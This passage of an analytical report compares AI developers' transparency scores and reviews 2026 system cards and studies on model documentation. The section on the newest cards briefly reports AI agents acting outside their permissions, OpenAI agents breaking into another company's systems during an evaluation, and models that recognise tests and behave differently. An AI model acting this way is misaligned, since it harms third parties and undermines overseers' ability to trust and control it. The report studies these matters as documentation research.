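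### Results for ethical issues

The table gives each company's total score and the share of indicators it met in five groups that include ethical issues. The computing group covers energy, carbon and water as well as hardware.

| Company | Total | Data acquisition | Computing | Risks | Acceptable use | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% | 86% |
| Writer | 72 | 58% | 100% | 40% | 80% | 86% |
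| AI21 Labs | 66 | 92% | 22% | 60% | 80% | 71% |
| Anthropic | 46 | 25% | 0% | 60% | 100% | 29% |
| Google | 41 | 33% | 11% | 20% | 80% | 29% |
| Amazon | 39 | 17% | 11% | 40% | 80% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 35 | 8% | 0% | 60% | 60% | 14% |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 17% | 44% | 20% | 60% | 0% |
| Meta | 31 | 33% | 22% | 20% | 40% | 14% |
| Alibaba | 26 | 17% | 11% | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Mistral | 18 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 60% | 14% |
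| Midjourney | 14 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 60% | 29% |
| xAI | 14 | 0% | 11% | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Average | 41 | 31% | 26% | 32% | 69% | 29% |

The top three companies all sell mainly to other businesses. The researchers suggest that business customers demand more information because they take on some of a model's risks when they build on it.

Companies disclose little about where their training data comes from. In 2023 no company earned a point for stating the copyright or licence status of its data. The 2025 indicators instead cover the main sources of each type of data, including licensed data and what the company paid for it. Only IBM named its licensed sources, although the press has reported many licensing deals. Eight companies met none of the five indicators on the size, make-up and accessibility of their data.

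Labour counts for less in the 2025 edition than it did in 2023, with three indicators instead of seven. Wages, workers' locations and labour protections each had a separate indicator in 2023 but now share one. The other two cover the sources of human-made data and the instructions given to workers. IBM met all three 2025 indicators, while Midjourney, Mistral and xAI met none. A company that published wages but not locations could have earned a point in 2023, but probably would not in 2025.

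Ten of the 13 companies disclosed none of the key information on environmental impact. IBM and Writer met the indicators for energy and water. Meta reported that training Llama 4 emitted 1,999 tonnes of greenhouse gases, based on the local electricity supply. It also gave a "market-based" total of zero, because it matches its electricity use with clean and renewable energy.

Nine companies listed the risks they had considered, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published risk evaluations when they released their models. Twelve published evaluations of what their models can do. The 2023 indicators separated unintended harms, such as bias, from deliberate ones, such as fraud, but the 2025 indicators don't, so readers can't tell from these scores whether a company tested for bias.

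Every company published rules on who may use its model and for what. That is more than most uploaders on Hugging Face provide, but a rule against fraud doesn't show how often fraud happens or what the company does about it. A separate group of indicators covers monitoring after release, including how companies report misuse and security incidents. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI met none of these indicators.

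The seven impact indicators cover products, user numbers, large customers, government contracts and benefits. None covers harm, and the 2023 indicator on redress for harmed users is no longer included.

Under the 2025 rules, a company can also earn a point without publishing the information, by stating that it doesn't have it and naming who does. This probably explains why the company Writer met all five indicators on usage data, although no company published detailed statistics on how much people use its model. Writer had told the researchers that it lacked key information from its customers.

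### The five companies in the middle

Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, and all scored between 31 and 46. The researchers place them fourth to eighth, but by the published totals Meta is ninth, one point behind DeepSeek. (One passage gives Anthropic 43 and Meta 28, which doesn't match the totals either.)

The researchers suspect that these companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one. They know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates what its members disclose.

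Companies with similar totals can disclose different things. Anthropic and OpenAI had the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators, and OpenAI met only two that Anthropic didn't. Meta's results matched those of each of the other four companies on fewer than 70. Of the 21 indicators for data acquisition and computing, Meta met six, Google five, Amazon and Anthropic three each, and OpenAI one. Meta therefore ranks first among the five on these indicators, although its total is the lowest.

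### How much of the fall is a fall in disclosure

The average transparency score was 37 out of 100 in 2023, when ten companies were scored. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scored 14 developers on the same 100 indicators, and the average rose to 58. Much of the improvement came from asking companies, for the first time, to write reports. On average, each company published new information on about 17 indicators.

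AI21 Labs benefited most visibly, with its score rising from 25 in 2023 to 66 in 2025. In 2023 it earned no points for the resources behind its model. New information accounted for roughly half its points in 2024. The rise reflects real disclosures, but it is uneven. In 2025 the company met 11 of the 12 indicators on acquiring data but none of the five on the data's properties, and it stopped giving the energy and emissions figures it had published a year earlier.

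The fall from 58 to 41 is harder to interpret because the researchers changed several things at once, starting with the set of companies. By their published scores, the nine companies in both editions fell by five or six points, from an average of about 55 in 2024 to about 49 in 2025. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5, while the five companies that dropped out had averaged more than 60. About two thirds of the 17-point fall therefore comes from the change of companies.

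Who wrote the reports also matters. All nine companies wrote their own in 2024, but Anthropic and Mistral did not in 2025. The seven that did so in both years fell by only one or two points on average. That average conceals large movements in both directions:

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 |
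| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 |

The other four companies each fell by less than ten points. The causes can be hard to separate. Mistral, for example, stopped writing its own report and also switched its flagship from an open model to a closed one.

In 2025, companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, compared with 25 for the others. Companies that write reports can reveal facts that no outside search would find, but they may also already be more open. To test the second explanation, the researchers looked at six indicators that depend on something public, such as downloadable weights or terms of use. Companies with their own reports met an average of 4.6 of these, compared with 3.5 for the others, so some of the gap probably reflects how open the companies are.

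Outside searches also miss relevant information. The researchers had an AI agent search for information on the six companies without their own reports. For an average of 13 indicators per company, the agent found relevant material that the human team had missed, and for an average of eight, the team found material that the agent had missed. The researchers used both sets of findings, but a company would still score lower if both searches had missed relevant material.

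A company that refuses to write a report reduces transparency. According to Stanford CRFM's results page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to report fell from 74% to 30%. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company said its team was too busy, and another said it didn't consider itself an AI developer.

The indicators changed too. Only nine of the 100 stayed the same, while 36 were adapted from old ones and 55 were new. Many became stricter. A company could once earn a point by describing its model's capabilities in general terms, such as "text generation", but now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for. To measure the effect of these changes, the researchers would have to score one year's reports with both sets of indicators.

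The clearest evidence of decline comes from comparing what the same company disclosed on the same subject in each year:

- OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 and named nobody in 2025.
- OpenAI had also described how reviewers and automated systems detect misuse of GPT-4, and when it warns or bans users. The system card for its later model o3 says much less about enforcement.
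- AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data in 2024 but not in 2025.
- Meta had listed the kinds of harmful output that Llama 2 should avoid. It published no similar list for Llama 4, and no technical report.

These examples, and the large falls at Meta and OpenAI, are good evidence that some important companies disclose less than they used to, but the 17-point drop is a poor measure of how much disclosure fell across the industry.

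### What yes/no scoring rewards

Soon after the first edition, four researchers published a critique through EleutherAI. They had worked on BLOOMZ, one of the models in the index, or belonged to institutions that had, so they had a stake in the result. They argued that giving every indicator equal weight rewards whatever is easiest to document. Releasing a model's weights and training data, which lets outsiders check a developer's claims, was worth 3 points out of 100. GPT-4 scored 48, although OpenAI had withheld its size, its data and its training method.

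EleutherAI also argued that the choice of questions creates hidden weights. The 2023 edition had three indicators on limitations: whether the company described them, whether it demonstrated them, and whether third parties could evaluate them. Limitations therefore counted three times as much as they would have with a single indicator. EleutherAI called the scoring "a mostly pay-to-win game" because a large company could hire staff to write something for every indicator, while a small research group could not.

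The 2025 edition still gives one point for publishing terms of use, which all 13 companies did, and one point for disclosing the pay, location and protections of data workers. A company's lawyers can write terms of use without the company learning anything new about its own conduct, but disclosing data workers' conditions may require information from several contractors and may embarrass the company.

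Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, defend yes/no scoring mainly as a way to limit subjective judgement. A narrow question with two answers is easier to score consistently, and agreement between the 2023 scorers reached a kappa of 0.67. They concede that the method ignores depth and gives a company that narrowly fails the same zero as one that publishes nothing. They also say they usually rounded up when a disclosure seemed to deserve half a point.

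To fix this, the researchers split complicated subjects into several simple indicators. This makes the scores more informative, but EleutherAI objects to it because every extra indicator makes the subject count for more. On open models, the researchers replied that releasing a model's weights helps a developer earn points on six indicators. EleutherAI found that OpenAI had earned points on five of those six for GPT-4 without releasing its weights.

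The stricter 2025 indicators partly address the complaint that some points are easy to earn. For example, a company now has to publish its code and prompts to earn a point for a reproducible evaluation. The complaint about weights remains, but it matters less for the companies at the top and bottom of the ranking. IBM would come first under almost any reasonable weighting, and Mistral, Midjourney and xAI would be near the bottom under most. The order in the middle depends much more on which subjects a reader considers important, so for those companies the results for separate groups of indicators are more useful than the totals.

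xAI is tied for last here, but a later xAI model did very well in the AI Transparency Atlas, so even an extreme result may change with a different list of questions.

Bommasani and colleagues warn against treating the total score as a measure of responsibility, since a company would earn the 2023 point for wages even if it disclosed paying one cent an hour. IBM's score of 95 therefore shows that the company answers questions unusually fully. The Stanford centre has partnerships with IBM and Google, which the researchers say did not affect the scores. It publishes the companies' reports for others to check.

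By mid-2026, the researchers had not published a fourth edition. The nearest recent counterpart is Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which tracks how 13 organisations publicly document the effects of their models after release. It describes progress as uneven and notes that developers increasingly share such information in private. A public index can't count those disclosures, and outsiders can't use them.

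## Which ethical issues the newest system cards cover

The longest system cards of late 2026 mostly report tests of how a model behaves, such as whether it helps with cyberattacks, misleads its users or ignores its instructions. They contain very little about the people, energy and data that went into the model. The large studies end in 2025, so these observations come from one reader's reading of a few documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They can't show how common these patterns are, and they don't cover the Chinese developers who make the leading open-weight models.

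### Two cards from September 2026

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic published a system card of about 210 pages for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. These are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser limits and is available only to vetted users.

| Chapter | Pages | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
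| Introduction | 3 | Training data, crowd workers, usage policy |
| Responsible Scaling Policy evaluations | 31 | Chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, catastrophic harm from a misaligned model |
| Cyber | 14 | Ability to find and exploit security flaws |
| Safeguards and harmlessness | 18 | Harmful requests, child safety, self-harm, eating disorders, bias, elections |
| Agentic safety | 13 | Malicious use of agents, influence campaigns, hidden instructions in what an agent reads |
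| Alignment assessment | 49 | Deception, honesty, evading oversight |
| Model welfare assessment | 27 | The model's apparent preferences and distress |
| Capabilities | 40 | Coding, science, professional work, languages |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) followed two days later. The newsletter Free Systems counted about 28,000 words in it. The two longest chapters before the one on severe risks are "Alignment", at 23 pages, and "Monitorability", at 28. Monitorability is how well people can detect a model's misconduct by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. Shorter chapters cover harmful requests, health and false statements.

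Both companies released newer models in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, part of a series of commentaries on system cards, Mowshowitz (2026) found "no meaningful differences" in Anthropic's introductory chapter on training and few surprises in the welfare assessment.

OpenAI has moved its assessment of severe risks closer to the front of its system cards. In September, the chapter on its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for those risks, was the tenth and began on page 71. In OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the assessment follows short sections on training and internal use. According to the outline in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that chapter also contains the general safety tests, which come after biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement.

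### Coverage of the seven dimensions

The table scores the two September cards on Reuel and colleagues' seven dimensions, using their 0-to-3 scale. The scores are rough because they are based mainly on headings, summaries and opening chapters. "No heading" means that no chapter or section title names the subject; for OpenAI, this covers only the nine chapters before "Preparedness". A card marked "No heading" may still merit a score above 0, because a developer can put a figure under an unrelated heading.

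| Dimension | Anthropic, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | About three pages on a named benchmark, and two on political bias: 2 or 3 | No heading |
| Sensitive content | Tests on harmful requests, child safety and self-harm: 2 or 3 | Tests on difficult conversations and on users under 18: 2 or 3 |
| Disparate performance | "Output quality varies by language", and results on two multilingual tests: 1 or 2 | No heading |
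| Privacy | A web crawler that avoids pages requiring a login: 0 or 1 | Data filtering "to reduce personal information": 0 or 1 |
| Environmental costs | No heading | No heading |
| Financial costs | No heading | No heading |
| Labour | Two sentences on crowd workers: 0 or 1 | No heading |

The privacy and labour scores are uncertain because the scale rates evaluations, whereas these statements describe precautions and commitments, so a strict coder would give them 0. Reuel and colleagues gave Anthropic 0 for labour on all nine of its releases up to 2025, so a lenient reading of the 2026 text could make Anthropic appear to have improved.

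Counting keywords would create a new problem with these documents. A program that searches headings for "bias" would count the benchmark on social stereotypes alongside a section of Anthropic's alignment chapter called "Self-recognition bias", which appears to concern how the model treats its own output rather than how it treats groups of people.

Some relevant material appears outside the cards. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the announcement of the November models, has a section headed "Data privacy", while the contents list of the September card has no privacy heading. The announcement also gives prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, which don't count towards the financial dimension.

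### Google's cards refer to one another

Google has kept closer to the original idea of a short document. Google DeepMind describes its model cards as "simple, structured overviews". Its index lists 28 cards for Gemini models, and it published or updated 16 of them in 2026. The card for Gemini 4 Argon dates from October.

Releasing models in quick succession encourages developers to write cards that depend on earlier ones. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, from July 2026, mentions hallucinations, work on resisting jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards) and occasional slowness under "Known Limitations". None of these belongs to the seven dimensions. Google refers readers to the Gemini 3.5 Flash card for more on limitations and for acceptable use. A coder who read only the newer card would record less than one who read both. A customer who read both would also have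 to work out which of the old limitations still applied to the new model.

Google DeepMind said in its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) that it was giving more essential information than in previous cards, and that it hoped details of the training dataset and intended uses would help developers build more responsible products. Yet the purpose it states for its cards, repeated in the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), is to cover essentials such as "known limitations, mitigation approaches, and safety performance". These three topics all describe the finished model, so someone writing a card for that purpose has no particular reason to mention annotators or electricity.

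### Issues that older codebooks have no place for

Model welfare is the clearest addition. The 27 pages on it in Anthropic's card cover automated interviews with the model, its choices between tasks, and signs of distress during training and use. Anthropic concludes that the model has a "mildly positive" perception of its circumstances. The most frequent concern in the model's interview answers was that its reports might be invalid because training could have taught it to answer positively. That possibility is also a good reason not to put much weight on Anthropic's conclusion. The five ethics prompts of 2019 and the seven dimensions would not capture any of this, since both assume that only people can be harmed.

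OpenAI covers emotional reliance in its section on users under 18, as one of six categories it tests. The others include self-harm and sexual content, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor in all six. OpenAI trains the model not to engage in romantic roleplay with teenagers or present itself as a substitute for real relationships. For users of any age, the model is not supposed to encourage exclusive or dependent relationships.

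Existing categories could cover this issue. It would fit under trust and autonomy, which is in Solaiman and colleagues' framework but which Reuel and colleagues left out, or under human-computer interaction in the MIT taxonomy. A researcher coding the newest cards could restore the omitted category instead of creating a new one.

The behaviour of autonomous agents takes up far more space. OpenAI's alignment chapter has sections on obeying restrictions, deceiving users and unintended communication between agents. In one test, the company simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks drawn from its staff's work, and GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the previous model. Anthropic monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1 and reports that the model sometimes acted outside its permissions, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. According to Anthropic, the model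 was trying to finish the user's task and had no goal of its own.

Such findings could fit under Rao and colleagues' category "AI system safety, failures and limitations", but they would sit beside warnings such as "makes mistakes". Timing is a bigger problem for older codebooks. Most of them treat harm as beginning when other people use a released model. These disclosures concern the developer's own use before release, which a codebook made for product documentation has no question about. OpenAI, for example, devotes a chapter to internal deployment and explains that it tightened controls on training and testing after "the Hugging Face incident", when its agents broke into that company's systems during an evaluation.

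### Labour, energy and training data

Anthropic says it will use only data-work platforms that share its belief in "fair and ethical compensation" and follow safe workplace practices. For details, it refers to wellness standards and its procurement contracts. Such contracts are normally confidential, so outsiders can't check the commitment, and Anthropic doesn't give the workers' pay, number or location. It made much the same statement in its June card for Claude Sonnet 5. Together with Mowshowitz's remark about the November card, this suggests that Anthropic carries the text over from one release to the next, like the copied warnings on Hugging Face.

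OpenAI mentions in its safety overview that some of its test requests came from human red-teamers, who try to provoke harmful answers. The overview doesn't describe their working conditions, and no heading in the chapters before "Preparedness" concerns labour.

Information about energy is even harder to find. Anthropic's five-page table of contents has no heading for energy, water or carbon, and OpenAI's nine chapters have none either. OpenAI says that monitoring the model's use of tools has a "significant compute cost", but that phrase is too vague to estimate the electricity or money involved.

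Neither company says enough about its training data for an outsider to judge what is in it, though Anthropic writes more than OpenAI. OpenAI writes one sentence, in which it calls its datasets "diverse" and says that it filtered them. Anthropic writes a full paragraph. It lists public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, and says that its crawler follows site owners' instructions and avoids pages behind passwords. Website operators can recognise the crawler's visits, so they can check part of this. However, Anthropic doesn't name individual datasets or give their sizes or proportions. Meta disclosed all of these for its first LLaMA model in 2023.

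### Why the labs' evidence is hard to compare

Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, an article for Free Systems, tried to help buyers compare these cards by condensing the main findings for each model onto something the size of a trading card. They gathered 22 model and system cards totaling roughly 476,000 words. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, some 160 times the length of the average Hugging Face card in 2022, and Anthropic's were the longest.

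System cards differ in content as well as length, which makes them hard to compare. Some developers write mostly about capabilities and others about safety or the decision to release, and they report anywhere from a handful of measurements to dozens. Developers also invent their own tests, often sensibly, because existing ones miss what worries them. As a result, even two long cards can have hardly any tests in common. Scores on a shared benchmark may not be comparable either, because one company may let its model reason for longer or use only some of the tasks.

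Benchmarks also become less useful once every leading model scores near the maximum, because small differences then mean little. Replacing them with harder tests makes it hard to compare new results with those of earlier models. In its card, OpenAI says it dropped two older tests because recent models had saturated them, and it warns that scores from previous cards are generally not comparable with the new ones. Its main benchmarks use conversations that earlier models handled badly, so the error rates don't measure how often harm occurs in ordinary use.

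Campsie and colleagues add that some of the most important properties are the hardest to measure, partly because a model may recognise a test and behave differently. This weakens the evidence on deception much more than the evidence on energy use, because observing a meter would not change its reading.

Earlier studies reached contradictory results on xAI. Campsie and colleagues describe Grok 4.6, from August 2026, as the first Grok model with any kind of extensive card. If they are right, the 93.5 points that the AI Transparency Atlas gave Grok 4 are even harder to explain.

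The Free Systems index now covers 28 models. Sixteen are from OpenAI and Anthropic, and two, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, are from Chinese developers. Readers who rely on the index will therefore learn most about OpenAI and Anthropic, which already publish the longest documents.

### Deeper evidence or a change of subject

In 2019, Mitchell and colleagues proposed that model cards include a section called "Ethical Considerations". They wanted developers to assess possible harms, but many developers wrote a sentence such as "this model may be biased". The 2026 cards for frontier models have chapters of safety evaluations instead of that section. This can be seen as progress, because publishing test results does at least part of what Mitchell and colleagues asked for.

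The developers also publish unfavorable findings about their own models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. It also raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Outside bodies, including METR and the UK AI Security Institute, tested some of the models, although Anthropic ran most of its evaluations itself. Six days after publication, OpenAI revised its card to state that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". It recorded the change in a public log, whereas Zhu found unannounced revisions to safety frameworks.

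The less favourable view is that attention has moved from present social harms to severe future risks. Page counts give this view some support, since Anthropic's chapters on catastrophic risk, cybersecurity and alignment fill 94 pages, compared with seven for bias, political even-handedness and elections together. OpenAI's new chapter order is also consistent with this view, as is the fall in bias and environmental scores that Reuel and colleagues measured up to 2025.

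But much of this material concerns the present rather than the future. Tests on self-harm, eating disorders and child safety concern people who use chatbots today. OpenAI judges that GPT-6 Astra has already reached its "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and its agents' misconduct has already affected another company. The system cards also cover deliberate misuse, which Rao and colleagues found that developers on Hugging Face rarely warned about. Both companies now test for it at length, and OpenAI's tests include requests for help with fraud.

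Anthropic's earlier releases also scored 0 on environmental costs, so the missing energy figures in 2026 continue an old omission and don't show that attention shifted to other issues. The evidence for such a shift is stronger at Meta, whose reporting on bias became vaguer.

How thoroughly the newest system cards cover an issue seems to depend less on how recent the issue is than on how a company would study it. Bias, self-harm, deception and even apparent welfare, which a company can investigate by running the model and recording what it does, have gained many pages. Wages, emissions and the origin of data still get a few sentences or none. To report on these, a company needs records from contractors, data centres and its own purchasing department, and it would be disclosing its own conduct rather than the model's.

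Page counts don't show how much coverage of other issues was displaced, because a card can add 27 pages on welfare without cutting any text on bias. A fairer test would code every passage in one developer's 2023 and 2026 cards with the same expanded codebook, then compare the depth of each issue as well as its share of the text. If the bias results took up a smaller share but had become more detailed, the share would have shrunk because the card grew elsewhere. Vaguer results would make the complaint about lost attention much stronger.

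## Why developers leave issues out: interviews, trials and legal duties

People who build and test AI models say they don't report on social issues because the work doesn't help sell the product, no rule requires it, the results could embarrass the company, or nobody has a good way to measure the problem. There is little evidence for these reasons, and experiments with better tools and fuller model cards have been too small to show what would change developers' habits. European and Californian laws now require developers to document some of the issues they leave out, but developers can give much of that information to regulators without publishing it.

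### What ten interviewees said

Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people in September and October 2025 to help explain the low scores they had given to foundation model releases. Five interviewees worked at companies, two at non-profits, two at universities and one at a civil society organisation. Seven were in the United States. All had experience with social impact evaluations, but several tested models rather than building them.

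An interviewee who works on model design at a US company said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The interviewee also called bias "something we downplay" in the current political climate, although the company still considers it to a reasonable extent.

Concern for reputation seems to make companies address some issues and stay silent about others. An evaluation developer at a Canadian company called the environment "a touchy subject" on which companies prefer to report nothing. But a university researcher said that companies give toxic output close attention because it is already part of their corporate risk management. The difference makes sense if companies mainly want to avoid bad publicity. Anyone can make a chatbot produce an insult and post it online, so a company gains little by not testing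 for that. Outsiders can't measure a company's electricity use, so withholding that figure is a much more effective way to avoid bad publicity.

Other interviewees described practical difficulties. One said that designing new ways to measure social impacts was "incredibly time consuming", and another said that there were too few researchers to do the evaluations. A startup employee found sensitive content easier to define and measure than most other issues, at least once the evaluator had chosen a cultural background.

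Reuel and colleagues conclude that developers rarely report on privacy and labour because reliable methods are lacking, but stopped reporting on the environment because their priorities changed. The explanation for the environment is convincing, since developers had published such figures before. The one for privacy is weaker, because the study's own data include 162 scores for privacy evaluations by outsiders. A company also doesn't need a new method to state what it pays workers, and the BigCode project did so for StarCoder by publishing a single hourly rate. Measuring the wellbeing of moderators employed by several contractors is harder, but that doesn't explain why most developers publish nothing about labour.

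The remark about politics also only partly fits the scores. The average score for bias fell before 2025 and then hardly changed. If the interviewee meant American politics in 2025, it may have kept scores low, but it can't have caused the earlier decline.

Ten interviews can show that some developers have a given reason for leaving issues out, but not how common that reason is. The researchers found their interviewees through professional contacts and got few responses from outside Europe and North America. They showed interviewees their charts before asking what explained the trends. Their question about barriers also suggested time, legal risk, reputational harm and resources as possible answers, so it isn't surprising that interviewees mentioned them. One of the researchers chose quotations to put the numerical results in context.

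Some of the explanations were also guesses about other organisations. The startup employee suggested that non-profits evaluate less widely because they have fewer resources. However, non-profits and companies had the same average release score, 0.56, and non-profits did better on environmental reporting.

### Obstacles inside organisations

A broader review, *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024), found many of the same obstacles in earlier research. It covered 37 proposed documentation methods and 22 empirical studies of how people use them. Winecoff and Bogen both work at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil society organisation.

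Documentation is often poor because the people who write it aren't the ones who benefit from it. An engineer may spend a day describing a dataset so that another team can avoid a mistake next year, but this work does little to help the engineer get promoted. Organisations therefore tend to neglect documentation unless a regulation or a client requires it. Under time pressure, staff copy text from documents about other systems or leave questions blank. If they wait until the end of a project to write the documentation, they may have forgotten why they made a decision.

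Some practitioners feel unqualified to speculate in ethics sections about the many ways people might use a model. Others worry that readers could assume a list of known concerns was complete and feel falsely secure. Practitioners also misunderstand how bias arises, and some wrongly say that it isn't relevant to their work.

Even staff who recognise a problem may lack the authority to fix it. Winecoff and Bogen describe an ethnographic study in which people who labelled data about human identity knew that race was too complex for a few mutually exclusive categories. Their organisation used such categories anyway because of business demands. A better documentation form would have let them record their doubts, but it would not have changed the dataset.

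Documentation doesn't reliably lead its readers to act, either. In another study in the review, practitioners who had documentation for a dataset were more likely to raise ethical concerns unprompted, though those without it often raised similar concerns once a researcher asked. Both groups struggled to turn their concerns into plans.

In their review, Winecoff and Bogen found little direct evidence that documentation improves how organisations govern AI. They chose publications that seemed informative for their questions rather than collecting every study that met fixed criteria, so the review can't show which obstacle is most common. They also call for more research on general-purpose models. Customers who use another company's general-purpose model often have only the document to go on, whereas a team adapting a colleague's model can ask about an unclear warning.

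### A tool that prompts for ethics sections

Bhat and colleagues tested whether software could prompt people to write about issues they would otherwise skip. Their tool, DocML, adds a model card panel to JupyterLab, a program in which data scientists write and run code. When users hover over a section title, DocML shows a short explanation of what belongs there. It also links to good examples, connects parts of the card to the code they describe, and warns users about empty sections when they export the card.

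The researchers randomly divided 16 people into two groups of eight, one with DocML and one without. All had shared a machine learning model before, but four had never written documentation for a model's users. Participants received some code and a poor, incomplete model card with three planted inconsistencies. In the first task, they chose between two models and improved the card. In the second, they built another model from the same data and updated the documentation. Each task took about 20 minutes.

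| Result | With DocML | Without DocML |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who added ethical content | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Planted inconsistencies corrected, out of 24 | 9 | 10 |
| Participants who left the code notes and the card inconsistent in the first task | 2 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

All three participants who wrote about ethics noted that the model used sensitive information, in two cases race and ethnicity. One also described how the model could affect two groups of people. Many published cards lack such specific statements. DocML helped participants keep the card consistent with their notes in the code, but it didn't help them find the planted errors.

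Random assignment makes this a proper test of cause, but the groups were very small. Suppose the tool had no effect and three of the 16 participants would have written about ethics anyway. The probability that all three would land in the DocML group by chance is:

8/16 × 7/15 × 6/14 = 0.10

A result this favourable to DocML would therefore occur one time in ten even if the tool had no effect. One of the three had no access to DocML until the end of the second task because of a technical fault, so the tool may not have prompted that person's text.

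Bhat and colleagues also acknowledge that a laboratory is a poor place to study reminders. They had just told both groups about the model card proposal, which few developers would have in mind on an ordinary working day. Reminding the comparison group in this way could make DocML look less useful than it is. But participants also had no employer who might object to what they wrote. A prompt won't help much if the legal department wants to remove a sentence saying that a model uses race, though it may help someone who forgot to include it.

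### Fuller cards for 42 models

If companies prioritize work that helps adoption, evidence that good documentation attracts users could persuade them to write more. Liang and colleagues tested whether it attracts users by adding detailed model cards to 42 popular models on Hugging Face that had no card or one of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote the new cards, which averaged almost 600 words and took about 40 minutes each.

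They uploaded 26 cards in one week of November 2022 and 16 the following week, then compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after each upload. The comparison group was 92 similar models that still had little or no documentation. This difference-in-differences design subtracts the change in the comparison group's downloads from the change for the models with new cards, so that a general rise or fall in downloads isn't mistaken for an effect of the cards.

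In the first batch, downloads rose by 2.2% for models with new cards and 2.4% for the comparison models, so the estimated effect was −0.2 percentage points. In the second batch, downloads rose by 29% for models with new cards (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%) and did not change significantly for the comparison models.

Chance explains the difference between the batches at least as well as the US Thanksgiving holiday, which Liang and colleagues suggest may have hidden an effect in the first batch. A few models with unusual growth could strongly affect an average of 16. Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads, and it would also have affected the comparison models.

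The researchers don't report assigning the new cards at random. They drew the comparison models from a pool that met the same conditions, which makes the two groups more comparable, but the groups could still have differed in ways that affect downloads. The results are therefore weaker evidence of cause than a randomised trial of the same size, and Liang and colleagues call for larger randomised studies.

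Even a clear rise in downloads wouldn't show that users value ethical information. The new cards contained much more than warnings, and other parts, such as the instructions for use, could have attracted people. To isolate the effect of a risk section, researchers would have to give some models a full card and others the same card without that section. The trial also didn't measure whether the models' developers wrote better cards afterwards.

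The 40 minutes may be the more useful result. Lack of time alone is a poor reason to leave a small model's card blank. However, an outsider can only summarise what is already available or easy to test. A developer would need much longer to find out what contractors paid their annotators.

### A template that scores completeness

Another proposed remedy is a better documentation form. In *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2025) offer the Comprehensive Responsible AI Model Card Framework (CRAI-MCF). They studied the documentation of 240 popular open projects, collected 217 separate items that a developer could report, and arranged them into eight modules, including "Data", "Feedback" and "Broader Implications".

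CRAI-MCF is meant to tell developers what to write first and when they have written enough. Each item has a weight:

weight = number of projects that report the item / 240

A module is complete when the weights of the items a developer has filled in reach a threshold:

threshold = (module's share of observed reporting + module's share of all items) × total weight of the module / 2

In the paper's example, a module has a total weight of 2.4, and its two shares are 0.18 and 0.14. The threshold is (0.18 + 0.14) × 2.4 / 2, or 0.384. Three completed items with weights of 0.12, 0.09 and 0.05 add up to 0.26, which is too low. Two more, with weights of 0.08 and 0.06, bring the sum to 0.40, so the module passes with five items and about a sixth of its total weight.

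These weights could preserve the gaps that the template is supposed to fill. An item that 200 projects report gets a weight of 0.83, while one that two projects report gets 0.008. A developer who follows the recommended order would leave the rarely reported item until last, however much it mattered to the people affected. Yang and colleagues say that the weights measure how common an item is, not how important. Each module has its own threshold, so developers can't make up for an empty module on social effects by writing more about training. But a module's threshold is lower if other developers have neglected its subject.

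The researchers applied the template to the documentation of another 80 projects. Coverage of "Feedback" and "Broader Implications" was low for every kind of task, including medical and legal ones, while technical details were much more complete. Ranking items by their likely consequences would correct this imbalance more than ranking them by current practice.

Yang and colleagues also asked 23 volunteers to compare ordinary documentation with a CRAI-MCF version for three models. In 58 of 62 answers, the volunteers preferred the new version for understanding the model quickly. The paper reports that they read it faster, but nobody timed them, and everyone saw the versions in the same order. The survey is reasonable evidence that people like the layout, but it doesn't show that developers who use the template disclose more.

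### What European and Californian law requires

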